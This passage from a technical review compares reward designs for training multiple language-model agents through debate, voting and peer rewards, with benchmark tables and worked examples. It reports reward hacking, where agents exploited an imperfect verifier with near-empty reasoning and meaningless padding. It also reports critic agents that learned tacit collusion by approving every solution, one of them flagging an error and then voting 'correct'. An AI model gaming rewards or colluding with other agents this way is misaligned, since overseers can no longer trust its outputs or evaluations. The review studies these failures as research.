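| | DEAR | 12.5 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Wrong minority, right majority | Ordinary debate | 65.2 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| | DEAR | 84.2 | 82.5 | 94.5 | 86.7 |

ARC-C is a set of school science questions. Agents moved toward wrong majorities less often and toward right ones more often, as one would hope. Some rates must rest on few cases, because the team answered 94% of the 400 GSM8K test questions correctly. DEAR averaged 72.3% across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate, and used a third of the tokens.

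A debate about physics suggests how controllers that cannot judge arguments might still help. Three agents have to infer the number of loops in a diagram from a formula containing $1/(4\pi)^6$. One agent correctly answers three, and the other two answer six. All three start at a temperature of zero. The controllers then isolate the dissenter and set its temperature to 0.10, while the other two read every agent's response at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.70. The dissenter derives that each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$. One of the other two rechecks the formula and reaches the same conclusion. In the next round, the remaining agent reads both derivations and switches to three.

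Isolating a dissenting agent gives it time to strengthen its case if it is right and a chance to find its mistake if it is wrong. The controllers could learn to isolate dissenters without any signal of whether the dissenter is right.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why the controllers need a shared reward. First, they write that the group's result depends on both controllers together and cannot be credited to either one. This claim is too strong, because a trainer could rerun a debate with one controller switched off and measure the difference. Second, their training algorithm assumes a common goal, because it updates the controllers in sequence and passes one estimate of the advantage from the first to the second. This reason is sound for that algorithm. Neither reason implies that debaters need a shared reward. DEAR also avoids the main danger of sharing a reward, because its debaters,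 like Kimi K2.5's sub-agents, are frozen.

### A price for each kind of change

Conditional Progressive Pruning, the method in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), also selects what frozen agents read, but it rewards individual decisions. It works with three different models over three rounds. Before an agent revises its answer, a small network goes through the previous responses one by one, starting with the agent's own, and keeps or removes each based partly on the responses it has already kept.

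The reward for a decision depends on whether the agent's answer was right before and after it:

| Agent's answer | Response kept | Response removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | $k\,a$ | $a$ |
| Right to wrong | $-2a$ | – |
| Wrong to right | $+2a$ | – |
| Stays wrong | $-a/(N-1)$ | $-a/(N-1)$ |

The scale $a$ is 1 for the first revision and 1.5 for the second. With three agents and $a = 1$, the network receives $-0.5 - 0.5 + 2 = 1$ when an agent stays wrong for two decisions and becomes right at the third, so the total reward is still positive after a late correction. Changing a right answer to a wrong one and back within a round earns zero, which is less than the reward for keeping the right answer. Each decision also receives a discounted share of the rewards for later decisions that it affects.

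The factor $k$ controls how much the agents read. Ye and colleagues used $k = 1$ in their main experiments, where the network kept about 16 of 18 possible links. Setting $k$ to 0 from the start left nine links and reduced accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 65.2% to 59.5%.

The rest of the table matters less than its detail suggests. Replacing the graded values with +1 and −1 gave 64.3%, and using an untrained network gave 63.3%. Results varied between runs by about three points, and the test had only 100 questions. On MMLU-Pro, the method scored 66.3%, while a vote among independent answers scored 66.2% with a smaller computing budget, although the paper states that its method "ends the debate" on whether multi-agent debate is valuable. The method's lead over a comparable vote was larger on hard mathematics (68.2% to 64.0%) and graduate-level science (68.7% to 63.2%).

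### The price of being right alone

In the earlier debate, two agents answer A, one answers B, and B is right. The table shows the rewards each method gives if one revision remains. The values are based on a perfect verifier for MAPoRL, a reward of 1 for a correct team answer in DEAR, and $a = k = 1$ for pruning.

| The dissenter | MAPoRL: first answer, revision | SDRL: revision | DEAR | Pruning |
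|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out and loses the vote | 0.67, 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 per decision |
| Gives in | 0.50, 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 for the decision that changed its answer |
| Persuades both peers | 1, 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 per decision, and +2 for each peer's correction |

MAPoRL and SDRL reward an agent for keeping a correct answer even if it is outvoted, whereas UDPO's agreement bonus would favor giving in. In SDRL, if seven of eight revisions switch to a wrong answer and one stays correct, the correct one gets a large advantage, 2.65. But SDRL gives no extra reward for persuading others, so it adds no incentive to explain the answer well. MAPoRL does reward persuasion, though an agent's first answer also gets a higher reward when its peers correct themselves without help.

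DEAR does not distinguish between a dissenter that keeps its answer and is overruled and one that gives in. Pruning does, but it rewards the network that selects which responses agents read, just as DEAR rewards its controllers. Neither method trains the dissenter to defend its answer. They can only keep misleading responses away from it or show its argument to other agents.

### Without a way to check answers

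All four methods depend on knowing which answers are right. If a developer without gold answers used the team's majority answer as the target, most of the methods would reward agreement instead. In the same debate, the pruning table would count the dissenter's right answer as wrong, give −0.5 for each decision that left it disagreeing with the majority, and give +2 when it switched to the majority answer. SDRL would give the dissenter −1 for keeping its answer. MAPoRL's bonus for leaving a wrong majority could never apply, because the majority would always count as right. DEAR would provide no learning signal, since the final majority always matches itself.

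Park and colleagues point out that a perfect verifier would make gold answers unnecessary during training. But they needed gold answers to build their verifier, and a team with a perfect one could just pick the response it approved. Their verifier was imperfect, and agents learned to exploit it by writing answers with almost no reasoning. After the researchers penalised short responses, agents on ANLI added meaningless text. The researchers also had to add a separate check for reasoning and penalties for repetition and for writing after the final answer.

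A more practical approach is to train agents on tasks with checkable answers and then use them on other tasks. MAPoRL's gains carried over between mathematics and language inference. With GPT-4o-mini, DEAR controllers trained on mathematics raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 72.0% to 76.0%. This was about a third of the improvement from controllers trained on question answering.

These tests all have definite answers, but Liu and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on summarising news articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Two rounds of debate lowered the score from 36.0 to 32.9 for the SDRL model and from 35.8 to 32.8 for the model with ordinary training. Word overlap is a crude measure of a summary, but by that measure learning to debate mathematics did not reduce the decline.

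## Taking the reward from different models instead of copies

A developer who cannot check answers can take the training target from a model that makes different mistakes from the one being trained. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right. A model from another developer might be right where the first is wrong, and could correct errors that the first model's own votes would reinforce.

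### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each answer 30% of two-choice questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the questions. If they instead share most of their errors, both might be wrong on 24%.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 64% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 24% |
| They disagree | 42% | 12% |
| Error rate when they agree | 15.5% | 27.3% |
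| At least one is right | 91% | 76% |

When two models share most of their errors, an answer they agree on is hardly more reliable than one model's answer. Agreement between independent models is more informative, but it happens less often. If a coin toss settles disagreements, the pair is wrong on 30% of questions in both columns, so independence doesn't make the pair more accurate overall.

Real models show a similar difference. Yang and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to untrained models. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on 60.8% of the problems, and 8.6% of those shared answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed on 43.8%, and 4.1% of their shared answers were wrong. The shared answer was wrong on only 26 problems in the first case and 9 in the second, so the ratio of the two error rates is uncertain. Both rates are low partly because two wrong answers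 to an open-ended problem seldom match.

### Errors that cross company lines

Models from different developers can still make correlated errors. The earlier figure, that two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It applies to 71 models on questions with three wrong options, where choosing among those options at random would give 33%. The rate was 42% for 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with nine wrong options, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

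Some of this overlap may come from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions are rare, but they probably account for a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, because those models make few other mistakes.

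A developer could choose models that behave differently instead of relying on company names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how similar two models were by how much better their responses compressed together than separately, after subtracting the gain explained by character frequencies alone. They then tested the models on ten other benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Sorting pairs by how similar their responses were in meaning showed no such trend (0.141 and 0.139).

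So even the most different pairs shared more errors than would be expected by chance. Tieman and Markou studied existing pairs and did not test whether choosing the most different models improves a team.

### A weighted vote among four models

Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback (RLCCF), a method from Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, rewards four models for matching their joint vote. The models are Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each from a different developer. Each writes 16 responses to a question, and the program chooses the target

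$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{n=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{16} s_n\,\mathbf{1}[a_{n,k}=a],$$

where $a_{n,k}$ is the answer in model $n$'s $k$-th response and $s_n$ is the share of that model's responses that give its most common answer.

This weighting gives consistent models more influence. Suppose one model answers A in 12 of its 16 responses, while each of three other models answers B in 6 and spreads the rest over other answers. B leads by 18 votes to 12, but weighting each vote by its model's consistency gives A a total of $12 \times 0.75 = 9$ and B a total of $18 \times 0.375 = 6.75$. Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 on MATH-500.

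Training can break that link, however. A model that has collapsed to always answering 0 is perfectly consistent, so its 16 votes keep their full weight. If three other models each give the right answer in 9 of 16 responses, their weighted votes for it total only 15.2, and the wrong answer wins. An unweighted vote would have chosen the right answer by 27 to 16.

The models trained on 700 unlabeled mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four mathematics benchmarks. Each model trained alone for TTRL, using its own majority answers and the same number of votes per question.

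| | Untrained | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Vote of all four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

Most of the individual improvement also came from training each model separately, and RLCCF added between 0.2 and 1.5 points. RLCCF made a larger difference to the joint vote, raising its accuracy by 2.2 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.51%, while separate training slightly lowered it. With unweighted votes during training, the group reached 49.6%, so weighting the votes accounted for more than half of RLCCF's gain.

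Yuan and colleagues also argue that adding models makes the vote converge on the truth. Their proof assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero, which they consider reasonable for models from different companies. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured contradict that assumption.

### Two models that reward each other

In RLCCF a model's own responses still supply a quarter of the votes. Co-RL removes them from its target entirely. Two models with separate weights each write 12 responses, and each response earns 1 if it matches the majority answer of the other model:

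$$r_A = \mathbf{1}[a_A = \hat a_B], \qquad r_B = \mathbf{1}[a_B = \hat a_A].$$

The models do not read each other's responses. In the strongest version, they come from different families and one trains on rephrased questions. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics, code and science benchmarks. Each Qwen model trained with the Llama model listed below it.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Co-RL | Gold answers |
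|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 3.0 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead over training on gold answers depends on GPQA, where gold-answer training left the model at 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Without that benchmark, training on gold answers would be ahead. Gold-answer training also left Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse at GSM8K than before, so the gold-answer runs may have been a weak baseline.

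Co-RL trains two models, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with two TTRL models under equal training and sampling budgets. On three mathematics benchmarks, the joint vote of the smaller pair scored 66.9% with Co-RL and 64.9% with TTRL, while that of the larger pair scored 72.3% and 69.7%. This is good evidence that exchanging rewards helped. But eight responses from the Co-RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B alone reached 73.0%, slightly more than the joint vote with its weaker partner.

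TTRL's accuracy collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B, while Co-RL remained stable. By the end, Co-RL was about 22 points ahead on MATH-500 for both models. Exchanging rewards offers some protection against a fixed answer. If one model starts answering 0 to everything, it earns no reward for the change from its partner's votes. The partner learns nothing from the zeros because none of its own responses match them. But two models that both always answer 0 would still earn the full reward. The runs also lasted only two passes through the training questions.

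### Which starting points lead to the right answer

A peer that is a different model corrects more of the learner's errors but also supplies more bad targets. In the opening example, an independent peer is right on 70% of the questions the learner gets wrong, compared with 20% for a peer that shares most of the learner's errors. But the independent peer is also wrong on 30% of the questions the learner gets right, compared with 9% for the other peer.

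Yang and colleagues work out which effect wins on a single question. They treat all wrong answers as one and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the models' chances of answering correctly. With equal learning rates, these change at the rates

$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A).$$

Here $\phi(p)$ is the probability that a majority vote is right minus the probability that it is wrong, and $q(p)$ is a positive speed that falls to zero as a model becomes certain. By the theorem, both models become right if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and both become wrong if $p_A + p_B < 1$.

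Suppose one model starts with a 90% chance of answering correctly and a second with a 20% chance. The second improves because the first model's votes are nearly always right, while the first gets worse because the second's votes are usually wrong. The first starts further from 50% and moves more slowly, so the second rises above 50% while the first is still above it, and from then on both improve. Under TTRL, the second model would have become certain of its wrong answer.

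If the two models start with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 of being right, the same process makes both wrong, although the first would have become right on its own. Yang and colleagues emphasise that Co-RL enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right, but it also enlarges the set from which both end up wrong by the same amount. If all pairs of starting chances were equally common, each model would be right on half the questions under either method.

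The advantage therefore depends on models being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and the correlations in Yuan and colleagues' paper make this plausible. The theorem also leaves out training on other questions, which can correct some wrong majorities under TTRL.

### Opposite rewards for a proposer and a critic

Co-RL still rewards agreement, only with a different partner. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, presented at ICLR 2026, instead take rewards from a judged discussion. One agent proposes a solution, a second looks for mistakes, and a third reads both and gives a score $\tau$ from 1 (fatal mistakes) to 3 (correct). The rewards are

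$$r_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{\tau-1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = \frac{3-\tau}{2}.$$

The proposer's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so the two cannot both gain by agreeing. A critic that approves a solution earns nothing if the scorer approves it too. The scoring agent receives 0 for any readable score and −1 for an unreadable one, which gives it no reason to favour either side.

It is not rewarded for accuracy either, and the critic gains whenever the scorer accepts its objections, even if the solution is right. In the paper's example, the agents must find the length of a copper wire, which is about 5,000 cm. A solution with that answer scores 2 after the critic raises minor objections. A later solution miscalculates the wire's cross-section and answers 4,840 cm. Its critic misses this error and reports a different one that doesn't exist. The scorer rejects the criticism, so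 the less accurate solution gets 3 and the full reward.

By the end of training, 50.1% of the solutions that the reward marked as correct were correct, while the agents' accuracy was 45.8%. If both figures describe similar questions, the reward identified correct solutions only slightly better than random approval would have. Training with it still improved four agents based on Qwen2.5-3B by 0.7 to 2.2 points on seven benchmarks when each answered alone.

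Xue and colleagues also tested training without the scorer. Critics voted directly on whether a solution was correct, the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critics earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The average reward rose from about 0.8 toward its maximum of 1 as the agents learned to approve everything, while single-response accuracy stayed at the untrained level. In one debate, a critic announced a calculation error, repeated the faulty calculation and then voted "correct". The result comes close to directly demonstrating tacit collusion, which the opposed rewards prevented.

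Mixing models helped here too, but only in some settings. With two agents, pairing Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B raised average single-response accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 for two Qwen agents. But in a scripted conversation between agents, the two Qwen agents did better than the mixed pair on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the other.

### Whether the models grow alike

Models that learn to match each other could lose the differences that made their agreement informative. Yang and colleagues tracked how often the two models' majority answers matched. At the end of training, average agreement was 79.8% for pairs from the same family, 68.4% for different families, and 60.4% for different families with rephrased questions. Across twelve runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL (0.88). In a run with vision-language models, agreement stayed well below 100%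 while the majority answers became more accurate.

So the models did not become identical, but agreement is a poor measure of lost diversity. Two models that are each right on 80% of questions must agree on at least 60% of them, however different their mistakes are. How often the models give the same wrong answer is more relevant, but Yang and colleagues measured this only before training.

In RLCCF, the joint vote was 17.9 points more accurate than the average single response before training, and 14.8 points more accurate afterwards. The gap shrank more, to 12.8 points, when the models trained separately with TTRL. Much of the drop probably comes from each model becoming more consistent with itself, so that voting among its own responses corrects fewer errors.

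Yuan and colleagues present it as a benefit that the models converge. In their example, the four models settle on the same right answer after RLCCF, while models trained separately favour different answers, and the right one loses the vote. But if the models converged on a wrong answer, they would lose the disagreement that could have exposed the error.

A developer who has gold answers can reward useful differences directly. Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, warn that training for agreement can destroy diversity. They reward correct answers and varied reasoning, and add a bonus when a model that failed alone succeeds after a hint from a peer's correct solution. They also note that at least one of two models is right with probability $p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' accuracies and $p_{12}$ is the chance that both are right. If their accuracies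 are fixed, the two models can therefore solve more questions between them only if fewer are solved by both. An agreement reward discourages this, because it is highest when the models give the same answers.
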